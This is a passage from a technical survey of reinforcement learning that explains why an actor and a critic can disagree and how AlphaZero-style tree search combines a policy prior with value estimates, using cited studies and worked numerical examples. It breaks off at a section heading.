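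Two methods from 2025 avoid the problem by dispensing with a separately trained actor. Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025), in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, built a critic whose maximum is easy to find. For each state, one network proposes a set of actions, called control points, and another estimates their values Q̂ᵢ. The value of any other action is a weighted average:

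Q(s,a) = Σ wᵢQ̂ᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (|a − aᵢ|² + c(Q̂ₘₐₓ − Q̂ᵢ))

Here aᵢ is a control point and c sets the amount of smoothing. The curve is a weighted average of the control points' values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. As the action a approaches the best control point, that point's weight grows without limit, so the curve reaches its maximum there. The agent can therefore find the best action by comparing the control points' values. Apart from exploration noise, it always takes the action it estimates to be best.

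This method, Q3C, scored about as well as TD3 on most of seven standard tasks but worse on Ant, a four-legged walker (3,698 against 5,168). On tasks with restricted actions, it scored higher:

| Restricted task | TD3 | Q3C |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 783 | 1,000 |
| One-legged hopper | 1,407 | 1,974 |
| Two-legged runner | 2,277 | 4,358 |

These are averages of ten runs that varied widely. For the hopper, the standard deviation was over 1,100 for both methods, so the difference there is weak evidence. On the two-legged runner, an older method whose critic can represent only one peak scored even higher, at 4,867. A less flexible critic can therefore be good enough if its maximum is easy to find.

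The second method, *Actor-Critic without Actor* (Ki, Ahn and colleagues, 2025), starts with a random action and moves it up the slope of the critic's estimate in several steps, adding a little noise along the way. The critic also learns values for noisy actions. Each of these values averages over the clean actions that could have produced the noisy one, so narrow peaks in the estimate mostly vanish in the early steps and reappear in the later ones. Because there is no actor to retrain, the agent's behavior changes as soon as the critic does. On simulated robots, the method learned faster than standard actor-critic agents and reached competitive scores. It still sometimes takes lower-valued actions, because it aims to choose actions with probability proportional to exp(wQ), where w is a constant.

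### Choices that the policy cannot express

Many actors for continuous control output a Gaussian distribution, which has a single peak. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of recorded behavior that passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A Gaussian fitted to these records may have its mean in the middle, where the agent hits the obstacle. Similarly, if half the recorded actions on the two-peaked curve are at −0.5 and half at 0.5, the fitted Gaussian has its mean at 0, where the critic's estimate is 0, so the policy's most probable action is worse than every action in the data.

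The training objective determines whether a Gaussian averages the two peaks or settles on one. Fitting a policy to recorded actions penalizes it for giving any of them a low probability, so the distribution stretches to cover both groups. SAC instead penalizes probability placed on actions with low estimated value, so its Gaussian usually settles on one peak, which may be the lower one. *AFU* (2024) demonstrates this with a toy problem whose rewards are given by a formula. When the researchers fixed the center of SAC's policy at a better action, the actor's training loss fell well below the level SAC had reached on its own, which shows that SAC had failed to find a better Gaussian that was available.

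*Expressivity and Statistical Trade-offs in Diffusion Policy Learning* (2026) notes that the limitation applies to log-concave distributions in general, which include the Gaussian. Mixtures of several Gaussians can have more peaks but are harder to train. Researchers have therefore turned to diffusion and flow policies, which convert random noise into an action step by step and can represent many peaks. *Refinement-Based Flow Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a way to train such a policy from a critic. The algorithm draws actions from the current policy, shifts them toward the distribution that the critic's values imply, and trains the policy to produce the shifted actions.

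If no setting of the actor's parameters produces the required distribution, more training cannot remove the disagreement. But a Gaussian can always narrow around one best action, so its single peak matters mainly when the objective or the data require several different actions in the same state.

### Penalties that hold the actor back

Some training objectives are designed to keep the policy from always choosing the highest-valued action. With an entropy bonus, the best policy is a soft-max of the action values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists use the same form to model choices between discrete options. This policy ranks actions in the same order as its critic, but the critic's values include future entropy bonuses, which can reverse the order that reward alone would give.

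*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes a small problem in which this happens. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state, the agent picks a second number, which earns 1 if it is within 0.1 of zero and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, every number earns −1. An agent maximizing only reward should go to the good state and then pick a number near zero.

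With a temperature of 1, the entropy bonus changes the answer. In the good state, the agent has to keep its choices within an interval of length 0.2, and a uniform distribution over that interval has an entropy of ln 0.2 = −1.61. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative.) In the bad state, the agent can spread its choices evenly over the whole range, which has length 2, so the entropy is ln 2 = 0.69.

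| | Reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good state | 1 | −1.61 | −0.61 |
| Bad state | −1 | 0.69 | −0.31 |

The bad state has the higher total, so the best policy under this objective goes there about 57% of the time. SAC did worse because its Gaussian settled in the middle of the numbers that lead to the bad state. PPO learned to go to the good state.

The researchers also trained a separate set of action values without the entropy bonus, and these were higher for the good state. SAC's actor therefore agreed with its own critic and disagreed only with the critic trained on reward alone. An observer who measures a value gap using a critic whose objective differs from the actor's may find a conflict that does not exist inside the agent. The problem also occurs outside contrived examples. With a realistic model of a quadcopter, SAC always failed to learn to follow a path, while PPO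 could succeed.

PPO's clipping rule also holds the actor back temporarily. If each batch of experience raised an action's probability exactly to the usual limit of 1.2 times its old value, an action that started at 10% would pass 50% after nine batches.

The restraint can be permanent in offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behavior. Because the agent cannot try anything new, its designers often penalize it for departing from the records. A common objective is the average estimated value minus 1/w times the KL divergence from the recorded policy μ. The policy that maximizes this objective is proportional to μ(a|s) exp(wQ(s,a)).

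This formula is the same as the update that cut left turns at the junction from 90% to 55%. An online agent can apply the update again and turn right even more often. An offline agent whose records show 90% left turns stops at 55% when w = 10, because the recorded policy never changes.

The right strength for the restraint is hard to know in advance. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) varied a penalty that lowers the critic's estimates for actions unlike those in the data. The task was to move two cubes with a simulated robot arm. The actor stayed closest to recorded behavior at a penalty strength of 2 but succeeded most often at 10.

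### Information that only the critic receives

Designers who train an agent in a simulator can give the critic information that the actor will not have after training. In 2017, for example, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues trained robots with a critic that received the exact positions of objects and an actor that received only camera images. The trained robot did not need the critic, so it could work without those positions.

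An actor trained this way can disagree with an accurate critic and still make the best choice available to it. Suppose a prize worth 1 is at the end of the left passage on 60% of visits and at the end of the right passage on the other 40%. Only the critic receives the prize's location. The actor's best policy is always to go left, which earns 0.6 on average. On the 40% of visits when the prize is on the right, the critic correctly values left at 0 and right at 1, so the value gap is 1.

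The average value gap is 0.4, even though no policy using only the actor's information could earn more reward. A fair comparison would average the critic's values over the situations the actor cannot tell apart. Those averages are 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, so the actor and critic no longer disagree.

### Different discount factors

In the policy gradient theorem, later visits to a state count less, so an actor's update at step t should be multiplied by γᵗ. Most programs omit this factor but still train the critic on discounted rewards. With γ = 0.95, an update at step 59 should have about 5% of the weight of one at step 0, but these programs weight the two equally.

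The missing factor does not affect which actions have a positive advantage, so it would do no harm if the actor could change its choice in each state independently. But a neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so an update that improves later choices can worsen earlier ones. The actor may then take a lower-valued action early in an episode because of training in later states that contribute little to the discounted return.

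Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, compared PPO with and without the weighting that shrinks updates from later steps. They used 12 tasks, each combining a simulated robot with a discount factor. Even by discounted return, the usual version, which omits the weighting, did better in 8 tasks. They suggest that the later steps help the network learn useful features. To test this, they added a second policy output that never controlled the robot and used it to train the network's shared layers on the later steps. This agent roughly matched the usual version in 5 of those 8 tasks.

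They then reversed the sign of the reward from the point where γᵗ fell below 0.05, so later steps rewarded the opposite of what early steps had. The usual version did much worse than the corrected one in 10 of the 12 tasks. Leaving out the factor therefore helps when early and late steps call for similar behavior and hurts when they do not.

The critic can also discount future rewards differently from the standard people use to judge the agent. Suppose one action pays 1 now and another pays 2 in ten steps. The second gives more total reward, but a critic with a discount factor of 0.9 values it at 0.70 and ranks it lower. The agent may still learn better from such a critic. In experiments where the goal was total reward, PPO usually did worse with an undiscounted critic than with a discounted one, partly because undiscounted returns are noisier. The results also suggested that good features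 for predicting rewards far into the future are harder for a network to learn.

### Different features

An actor and a critic often share the lower layers of one network, which turn raw input such as an image into features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the critic's training signal dominates, the features may be good for predicting returns but poor for improving the policy. If the actor's signal dominates, the critic may become inaccurate.

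In 2021, Roberta Raileanu and Rob Fergus argued for using separate networks for the policy and the value estimates. Two levels of a video game may look alike at the start and call for the same first move, but have different values because one is longer. A shared network that learns to tell the levels apart to predict their values may also base its moves on details that are irrelevant in a new level. Raileanu and Fergus reported that agents with separate networks learned faster and did better on new levels.

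Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what the separate networks learn. They trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and estimated how much information the features contained about various things. For PPO, separating the networks changed these amounts as follows, compared with a shared network:

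| Information about | Actor's features | Critic's features |
|---|---|---|
| Which level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return from the current state | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

They illustrate the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It accepts or rejects each part, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. If the agent always decides correctly, the expected return depends on how many parts are left, not on whether the current part is defective. The most compact features for a perfect critic therefore omit whether the part is defective, which is what the actor needs. With only those features, the actor could do no better than reject every part. The actor's ideal features show only whether to accept or reject, which is too little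 to predict the return.

Separate networks also performed better than a shared network with four times as many parameters. Garcin and colleagues did not measure how often the actor and critic disagreed, but their results suggest that the two can make errors in different situations, such as new levels. An actor with its own network still depends on the critic, because it learns from the critic's advantage estimates. These estimates tended to steer the agent toward experience that was informative for the critic, which generally lowered performance.

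### Letting the critic choose

A value gap does not show whether the actor or the critic is wrong. One test is to let the critic choose among several actions the actor proposes and see whether the agent earns more reward.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CGAR*, used SAC's critic to help choose actions during training. At each step, their program sampled several actions from the actor's distribution, estimated their values, and picked one with probability proportional to exp(Q). They expected the critic to be a better guide than the actor because the actor learns from it, as a student learns from a teacher. To support this, they trained one image classifier on correct labels and an identical one on the first classifier's outputs, and found that the second learned more slowly.

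The average return during training was higher than SAC's on all six tasks, but only by about 2% overall, and the differences were smaller than the standard deviations across five runs. The classifier experiment shows only that a student lags behind its teacher, and a critic whose actor lags behind it can still rank the wrong action highest.

Lin and colleagues found much larger effects in offline learning. They trained an actor only to imitate recorded behavior, froze it, and then trained a critic separately. At each decision, the actor generates N actions and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. Offline actors usually learn from the critic, but this one never does.

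They tested the method on 30 simulated maze, object-handling and puzzle tasks. With a critic trained by implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline method, it had an average success rate of 68.49%. An actor trained jointly with the same kind of critic averaged 47.89%, and the imitation actor alone averaged about 14%.

That comparison changes two things at once, since the joint agent had learned from its critic and also proposed only one action per decision. Further tests varied the number of proposals (success rates in percent, all with an IQL critic):

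| Proposals per decision | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, jointly trained actor | 32 | 64 | 72 | 65 | 69 | 66 |
| Puzzle, imitation actor | 0 | 32 | 64 | 76 | 78 | 76 |
| Two cubes, imitation actor | 5 | 69 | 77 | 69 | 69 | 62 |

The first row uses the same actor and critic throughout. Letting the critic pick from four of the actor's proposals more than doubled the success rate, so the critic's ranking contained useful information that the actor had not learned. Replacing the jointly trained actor with an imitator raised the best score only from 72% to 78%, a difference within the variation between runs. Most of the gain on the puzzle therefore came from letting the critic choose. Having more proposals was not enough by itself, since picking at random from 32 proposals on the cube task gave a success rate of 7%.

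### Why the highest estimate can be a bad choice

On the cube task, the success rate fell from 77% with four proposed actions to 62% with 32, even though the critic had more good actions to choose from. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to actions whose values the critic overestimated.

Picking the action with the highest estimated value favors actions with high true values, but also actions whose values the critic greatly overestimates. Comparing more proposed actions would still tend to help if the critic's errors were about the same size for all actions, but they are usually largest for actions that are rare or absent in its training data.

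A simple model shows the effect. Suppose 95% of proposals are familiar actions, with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the critic estimates these perfectly. The other 5% are unfamiliar actions that are worth 0 but have an estimated value of 2. The agent picks an unfamiliar action whenever there is one among its N proposals. Otherwise it picks the best familiar action, which is worth N/(N + 1) on average. Its expected reward is therefore

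0.95ᴺ × N/(N + 1)

| Proposals | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

As on the cube task, the result improves as the number of proposals rises to four, then declines. The critic ranks 95% of the actions perfectly, but a thorough search finds the few that it overrates. An actor may therefore do better if it doesn't find the critic's maximum.

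Overestimates can also spread during training. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) traces this to Q-learning's training target, which uses the highest estimate for the next state. If the critic overestimates the next action it rates highest, the error also raises the target for the previous action. An agent that can act will eventually try the overrated action, receive a lower reward than predicted and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't, because its data are fixed. Training two critics and using the lower estimate reduces the error, but Durkin and colleagues argue that it does not solve the problem for offline agents.

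An actor that learns from such a critic drifts toward the critic's mistakes. Lin and colleagues measured the share of an actor's actions that fell outside a region meant to contain 95% of imitated behavior. The share was 6.8% for an actor trained only to imitate, 16.8% for one trained to maximize estimated value while staying near the data, and 31.3% for one that imitated recorded actions in proportion to their estimated advantage. For the last two actors, the critic tended to give the actions outside the region higher ratings. Training the actor to agree more with the critic had therefore also taken it further from the data that supported the critic's estimates.

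Durkin and colleagues designed a controller for industrial plants that has no actor. At each step, it searches for the action with the highest estimated value after subtracting penalties for leaving the range of past operations and for changing the controls too quickly, so it may not choose the action its critic rates highest. They tested it on starting up a polymer reactor and on switching a paper machine from one product to another. In both, it earned more than an IQL agent and, on average, more than the best run in the historical records.

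## How tree search combines a policy prior with value estimates

AlphaZero-style programs evaluate hundreds of positions before each move, so they too risk choosing moves that their value estimates overrate. They limit this risk by using a learned policy to steer the search toward plausible moves and by averaging many evaluations of each move. The relative influence of the policy and the value estimates on the search's outcome changes as the search gets longer.

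### One simulation

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its neural network has a policy head, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value head, which estimates the expected result of the game for the player to move.

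Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts at the current position, called the root, and branches with every move the search tries. For each move a, the program stores the policy prior P(a), the visit count n(a) and the search value Q(a). In training, it runs 800 simulations per move. Each simulation has four steps: selection, expansion, evaluation and backup.

In the selection step, the program moves down the tree from the root, taking the move with the highest score at each position:

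Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

N is the total number of visits to the moves from that position, and c is the exploration constant. Researchers call this rule PUCT. The second term gives a large bonus to moves with a high prior and few visits. In some versions c grows slightly during the search, from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations with the usual settings.

Suppose that a position has two legal moves and that evaluations run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Move A has a prior of 0.9, and move B has a prior of 0.1. After 24 simulations, the search stands as follows, with c = 1.25:

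| | Visits | Search value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 21 | 0.5 | 0.251 | 0.751 |
| Move B | 3 | 0.6 | 0.153 | 0.753 |

The program selects move B and continues down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree doesn't yet contain. In the expansion step, it adds this position and runs the network on it once. The policy head's output becomes the prior for the moves that follow, and the value head's output becomes the evaluation. If the game has ended, AlphaZero uses the actual result as the evaluation instead.

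Backup carries the evaluation to the root. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its search value becomes the average of all the evaluations backed up through it. At each level, the program converts the evaluation to the point of view of the player to move. If the new position is worth 0.2 to the player at the root, move B's search value falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and its score falls to 0.625, so the next simulation selects move A.

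Traditional chess programs use alpha-beta search, which assumes that both sides play the moves with the best evaluations and so passes the evaluation of a single distant position back to the root. Silver, Hubert and colleagues argue that this passes on a neural network's largest errors, whereas errors tend to cancel in an average. A drawback of averaging is that if the search tries several weak replies before it finds a strong one, the evaluations of the weak replies remain in the average.

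The prior also determines which moves the search evaluates. Many programs give an untried move a search value of 0, so only the bonus can get it selected. If the best move is worth 0.6 and has nearly all of the prior, a search of 800 simulations will never try a move whose prior is below about 1.8%. The program would then never run the value head on the position after that move, even if the value head would rate it very highly.

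### What each head learns

AlphaZero trains the network on its own games. For each position, it records the share of visits π(a) that the search gave each move and the final result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. With p for the policy head's probabilities and v for the value head's output, the training loss is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term trains the value head to predict the result of the game. The second trains the policy head to match the search's visit shares. The third, weighted by a constant k, keeps the network's parameters θ small. No term compares p with v, so the loss does not penalize the network for preferring one move while assigning a higher value to the position after another.

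The two heads can disagree even when both have reached their lowest possible loss. If the search values in the two-move example stay at 0.5 and 0.6, a search of 100 simulations gives move A 75 visits and move B 25, so the policy head should give A a probability of 75%. The value head should learn the average result from each position, and if the search values are right, it will rate the position after B higher. A one-step lookahead will then rank B above A, while the policy head ranks A first.

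The policy head is trained to predict the outcome of one search, while the value head is trained to predict the result of a whole game in which both sides search before every move and sometimes choose a less visited move for variety. The value head therefore estimates the state value for the program with its search, not for a player that uses the policy head alone.

A policy head playing alone can be much weaker than the full program with tree search. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, has the same two heads and the same form of loss. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports an Elo rating of 3,055 for its policy head alone and 5,185 for the full program. On this scale, a player with a 200-point advantage wins about 75% of games. The full program may therefore win from a position that the policy head alone would lose.

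The policy and value heads influence each other through the layers they share. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained separate and combined policy and value networks on the same games. Combining them made move prediction slightly less accurate, but it reduced the error in predicted results and raised playing strength by about 600 Elo points. They attribute the gain in strength partly to faster computation but mainly to features that serve both purposes. Shared features may make the heads more consistent, but the heads can still rank moves differently.

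### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to find the position that follows each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the rules with a learned model. A representation function turns the board or screen into a hidden state, a set of numbers inside the network. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A prediction function gives a policy and a value for each hidden state.

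The search works as before but moves through hidden states instead of board positions. These states need not contain enough information to reconstruct the board, because the model is trained only to predict policies, values and rewards. For each training example, the program applies the dynamics function to five actions it took in a recorded game. At each step, it compares the predicted policy with the search's visit shares, the predicted value with a value target, and the predicted reward with the real one. The loss adds a term for rewards but still has none for consistency between policy and value.

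In board games, MuZero's value target is the final result. Atari games can last half an hour, so there it uses the rewards of the next ten steps plus the discounted search value at the end of them:

z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γ⁹u₁₀ + γ¹⁰ν₁₀

Here u₁ is the next reward and ν₁₀ is the search value ten steps later. The search value is an average built from predicted rewards and the value head's outputs, so the value head learns partly from its own estimates, as a critic does when trained on TD errors.

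AlphaZero rules out illegal moves throughout the search tree, but MuZero does so only at the root and relies on its prior to avoid them deeper in the tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that this is enough because the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to actions that never occur in its games. The prior therefore helps keep the search away from actions on which the model has had no training. A one-step lookahead used to test whether MuZero's policy and value heads agree could give those actions meaningless values.

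Atari scores have no common upper limit, so the PUCT bonus could be negligible in one game and overwhelming in another. MuZero solves this by rescaling search values so that the lowest in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A ten-point difference between two actions may therefore outweigh the prior when the values in the tree span a narrow range, but hardly matter when they span a wide one.

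MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, without being given the rules. Search helped the trained program much more in Go than in Atari. In Atari, the policy head already played well without search, and the benefit of more simulations leveled off at about 100. In Go, the advantage of search persisted throughout training. The policy head can therefore nearly match search in some games but remain well behind it in others.

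Schrittwieser and colleagues also replaced the policy and value heads with a single head for action values, and trained it by Q-learning without search. The resulting agent learned more slowly and reached a much lower score than the original on the Atari game Ms. Pacman. This is weak evidence for keeping a separate policy, because they also removed the search and changed the training targets.

*OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) extends MuZero so that the search can jump over a sequence of actions in one step when the policy gives the whole sequence a probability above 50%. A confident policy therefore influences how far ahead the program searches as well as which moves it tries. Across 26 Atari games, OptionZero's mean score was 1,054% of the human level, compared with 923% for MuZero.

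### Visit shares as the solution to an optimization problem

AlphaZero's designers did not derive PUCT from a stated objective. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found an objective that it approximately maximizes. For a position with M legal moves, let y be any policy over them. The objective is

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ KL(P ‖ y), where λ = c√N / (M + N)

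The first term is the expected search value under y. The second penalizes departures from the prior. For large N, its weight λ is close to c/√N, so quadrupling the number of simulations roughly halves it. A longer search therefore relies more on its value estimates and less on the policy head.

To find the best policy, one differentiates the objective with respect to the probability of each move. The derivative of KL(P ‖ y) with respect to y(a) is −P(a)/y(a). The objective therefore changes at the rate

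Q(a) + λP(a)/y(a)

As in the derivation with the entropy bonus, the probabilities must sum to 1, so at the maximum this rate is the same for every move. Calling the common rate α and solving for the probability gives the closed form:

y(a) = λP(a) / (α − Q(a))

The number α must exceed every search value, or some probabilities would be negative. As α rises from the highest search value toward infinity, the sum of the probabilities falls steadily from infinity to zero. The sum therefore equals 1 at exactly one value of α, which a computer can find by repeatedly halving an interval.

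A move's smoothed visit share is (1 + n(a))/(M + N), which is its ordinary share after adding one visit to every move. Replacing y(a) with this share in the rate above gives exactly the PUCT score. So each simulation selects the move for which an increase in probability would raise the objective fastest.

Let ŷ be the smoothed visit shares and ȳ the best policy. The PUCT score of a move, minus α, is then

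λP(a) [1/ŷ(a) − 1/ȳ(a)]

Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so ŷ cannot be above ȳ for every move. At least one move therefore has a bracket of zero or more, and the selected move does too because it has the highest score. So PUCT always selects a move whose visit share is at or below its share in the best policy, and the extra visit raises the move's visit share.

If the best policy stayed constant, every smoothed share would be within (M − 1)/(M + N) of it, where M is the number of actions and N is the number of simulations. This bound is about one percentage point with two actions and 100 simulations, and 3.5 points with 30 actions and 800 simulations. With 18 actions and five simulations, it is 74 points, which guarantees almost nothing. In a real search, the search values and λ keep changing, so the policy that the visit shares follow changes too.

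### A worked example

Return to the position with priors of 0.9 and 0.1, and hold the search values at 0.5 for move A and 0.6 for move B. After 100 simulations, λ = 1.25 × 10/102 = 0.1225. The closed form requires

0.1103/(α − 0.5) + 0.0123/(α − 0.6) = 1

The solution is α = 0.648. Move A's probability is 0.1103/0.148, or about 74%, and move B's is about 26%. Applying the PUCT rule one simulation at a time gives nearly the same result: 75 visits for A and 25 for B. Longer searches shift the shares toward the better move:

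| Simulations | λ | Move A (value 0.5) | Move B (value 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.231 | 84% | 16% |
| 100 | 0.123 | 74% | 26% |
| 200 | 0.088 | 64% | 36% |
| 400 | 0.062 | 50% | 50% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 37% | 63% |
| 1,600 | 0.031 | 27% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 11% | 89% |

The search values stay the same throughout this table, and B's is always higher. A program that played its most visited move would still choose A after 100 simulations, then B after 800. Choosing A after 100 simulations conflicts with the search values but not with the objective that includes the penalty. On that objective, the 74–26 split scores 0.516, copying the prior scores 0.510, and reversing the prior, with 90% on move B, scores 0.375.

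For two moves, setting their probabilities equal gives the approximate number of simulations at which the order flips:

N ≈ [2c(P_A − P_B)/(Q_B − Q_A)]²

In this example, B is better by 0.1, so the flip takes about (2 × 1.25 × 0.8/0.1)² = 400 simulations. If B were better by only 0.05, it would take about 1,600, and at 0.01 it would take about 40,000. With this prior, B has to be better by about 0.07 to lead after 800 simulations.

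A larger exploration constant c delays the flip. Doubling c to 2.5 moves it from 400 simulations to 1,600. PUCT explores in proportion to the prior, so a larger constant gives a misleading prior more influence over the search. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) point out this dependence on the prior in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, their study of agents whose surroundings have changed since training.

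Training can also remove the conflict over several rounds. Suppose the policy head learns the visit shares from each 100-simulation search exactly and uses them as the next prior, while the search values stay the same. Move A's probability then falls from 90% to 74%, 54%, 36% and 22% over four rounds. The policy head ranks the moves correctly only from the third round. Until then, it lags behind the search values, as an actor can lag behind its critic. With 800 simulations per search, one round is enough to correct the ranking.

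The example treats the search values as given, but after 100 simulations move B's value is an average of only about 25 evaluations, compared with 75 for A. The theorem holds whether or not these averages are accurate. When the search does not reach the end of the game, the evaluations come from the value head, so a longer search makes the choice of move depend less on the policy head's errors and more on the value head's.

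Many policy optimization methods reverse the KL divergence and penalize KL(y ‖ P). The resulting policy multiplies the prior by an exponential of the value. With the same λ, move A's share would be 80% after 100 simulations, 48% after 800 and only 0.3% after 10,000. AlphaZero's penalty grows without limit as y's probability for any move with a nonzero prior approaches zero, so a worse move loses its share much more slowly. With this penalty, move A's share in a long search is about 11/√N.

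### Small search budgets

If visit shares only approximate the best policy, a program could compute that policy exactly and use it instead. Grill and colleagues expected this to help most when there are few simulations. With five simulations, a move's visit share can only be a multiple of 20%, and if 18 actions are possible, most receive no visits. Visit counts also respond slowly to new information. Suppose move A has 75 visits and move B has 25 when B's search value rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The exact policy immediately gives B a probability of 65%, but B needs 51 more visits in a row to overtake A's visit count.

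They tested the idea on a scaled-down MuZero. Their modified program used the exact solution to choose the agent's actions, to select moves during the search, and as the training target for the policy head. On Ms. Pacman, with five simulations per action, it learned faster than the standard program and reached a much higher score. The advantage shrank as the number of simulations grew, and the two programs performed similarly from about 24 simulations. On a simulated running robot with 30 possible action components, the modified program also did better with few simulations, though that comparison had only three runs per setting.

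When Grill and colleagues made the changes one at a time at five simulations, most of the gain came from the new training target, and using the exact solution to act or to search added only a little. At 50 simulations, changing the training target or the action rule made no noticeable difference, but changing the selection rule within the search still helped slightly. They suggest this is because positions deep in the tree receive few visits even when the root receives many.

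At small search budgets, rounding in the visit counts can make the policy head disagree with the search values. The policy head learns the rounded shares and then supplies them as the prior for the next search. The penalty for moving away from the prior is a separate source of disagreement, which remains in the exact solution.

### New rules from the same theory

*Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025) designs new selection rules by reversing the procedure Grill and colleagues used to explain an existing one. The method starts with a rule that has no prior, such as the older UCT rule, which adds a bonus of c√(ln N/(1 + n(a))) to the search value. It finds a penalty whose derivative produces this bonus, then replaces that penalty with the corresponding divergence from the prior. Differentiating the divergence shows where the prior belongs in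 the bonus, which for UCT becomes c√(P(a) ln N/(1 + n(a))).

Weichart applied this method to a rule that also considers how much a move's evaluations vary. One of the resulting scores is

Q(a) + c₁P(a)σ(a)√N/(1 + n(a)) + c₂P(a) ln N/(1 + n(a))

where σ(a) is the standard deviation of the evaluations collected for the move. Across several benchmarks, the new rules matched or outperformed their counterparts without the variance term, at no extra computing cost. They also give visit counts another meaning. If two moves have the same prior and search value but one has evaluations that vary twice as much, a long search will visit it about twice as often. A difference in visits can then reflect uncertainty rather than a higher value.

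The RMCTS algorithm in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) separates visits from values even further. It divides the simulations among the moves in proportion to the prior before evaluating any of them. It then works back from the ends of the tree, computing the exact solution at every position and using it to average the values below. In the two-move example with 100 simulations, move A would receive about 90 visits but a final probability of about 75%.

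Frankston and Howard illustrate the calculation with a one-player game. Going left ends the game with a reward of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, between rewards of −3 and 2. The prior gives every choice a probability of 50%, so the average reward for going right, weighted by the prior, is −0.5, which is worse than going left. With about 1,000 simulations, RMCTS first computes a policy for the second choice that almost always takes the 2. It therefore values going right at about 1.98 and gives it a probability of 98.4%.

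RMCTS sets the number of simulations for each branch in advance, so it can evaluate many positions at once. In the board game Othello, a search of 1,024 simulations from one position took 8.9 milliseconds, compared with 390 milliseconds for the standard method. But RMCTS can't redirect simulations toward a move that turns out to be promising. Even so, in tests on Othello, Connect-4 and Dots-and-Boxes, networks trained with RMCTS matched the quality of those trained with the standard search in about a third of the time.

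## How the final move is chosen after the search

When a tree search ends, the program has a search value and a visit count for each move it tried. The same move usually has the highest value and the most visits, because the search spends most of its visits on moves with high values. But a high prior also attracts visits, and a value can change in the last few simulations. The program therefore needs a rule for cases where the most visited move does not have the highest value.

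### Five rules

*Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) lists two common rules for choosing the final move: play the move with the most visits, or play the one with the best average score. The *Alphazero Primer* in the documentation for Lc0, an open-source chess engine based on AlphaZero, gives most visits as the rule.

AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaGo Zero, also played its most visited move. Silver, Huang and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016) that this choice is less sensitive to outliers than picking the move with the highest action value, but they report no experiment comparing the two. The version that played matches searched for longer before choosing if different moves led on visits and on value. It used only value to decide whether to resign, giving up when no move had an estimated winning chance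 of at least 10%.

A fourth rule is to play the move with the highest lower confidence bound. This is a cautious estimate of the move's value:

L(a) = Q(a) − k σ(a) / √n(a)

σ(a) is again the standard deviation of the move's evaluations, and k sets how cautious the choice is. σ(a)/√n(a) is the standard error, the typical distance between an average of n(a) independent evaluations and the true mean. A move with few visits has a large standard error, so it needs a much higher average to be chosen.

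The fifth rule is to pick a move at random, with probability proportional to n(a) raised to the power 1/T. Programs use it in self-play to make their training games more varied. Between a move with 75 visits and one with 25, the rule picks the first 75% of the time at a temperature T of 1, and 90% at 0.5. As T approaches zero, the rule becomes the same as picking the move with the most visits. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, set the opening temperature to 0.3 for KataGo and 0.2 for Leela Zero in test matches between the two Go programs. When a program samples a less visited move, the cause is the random draw, as with ε-greedy exploration.

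### An outlier

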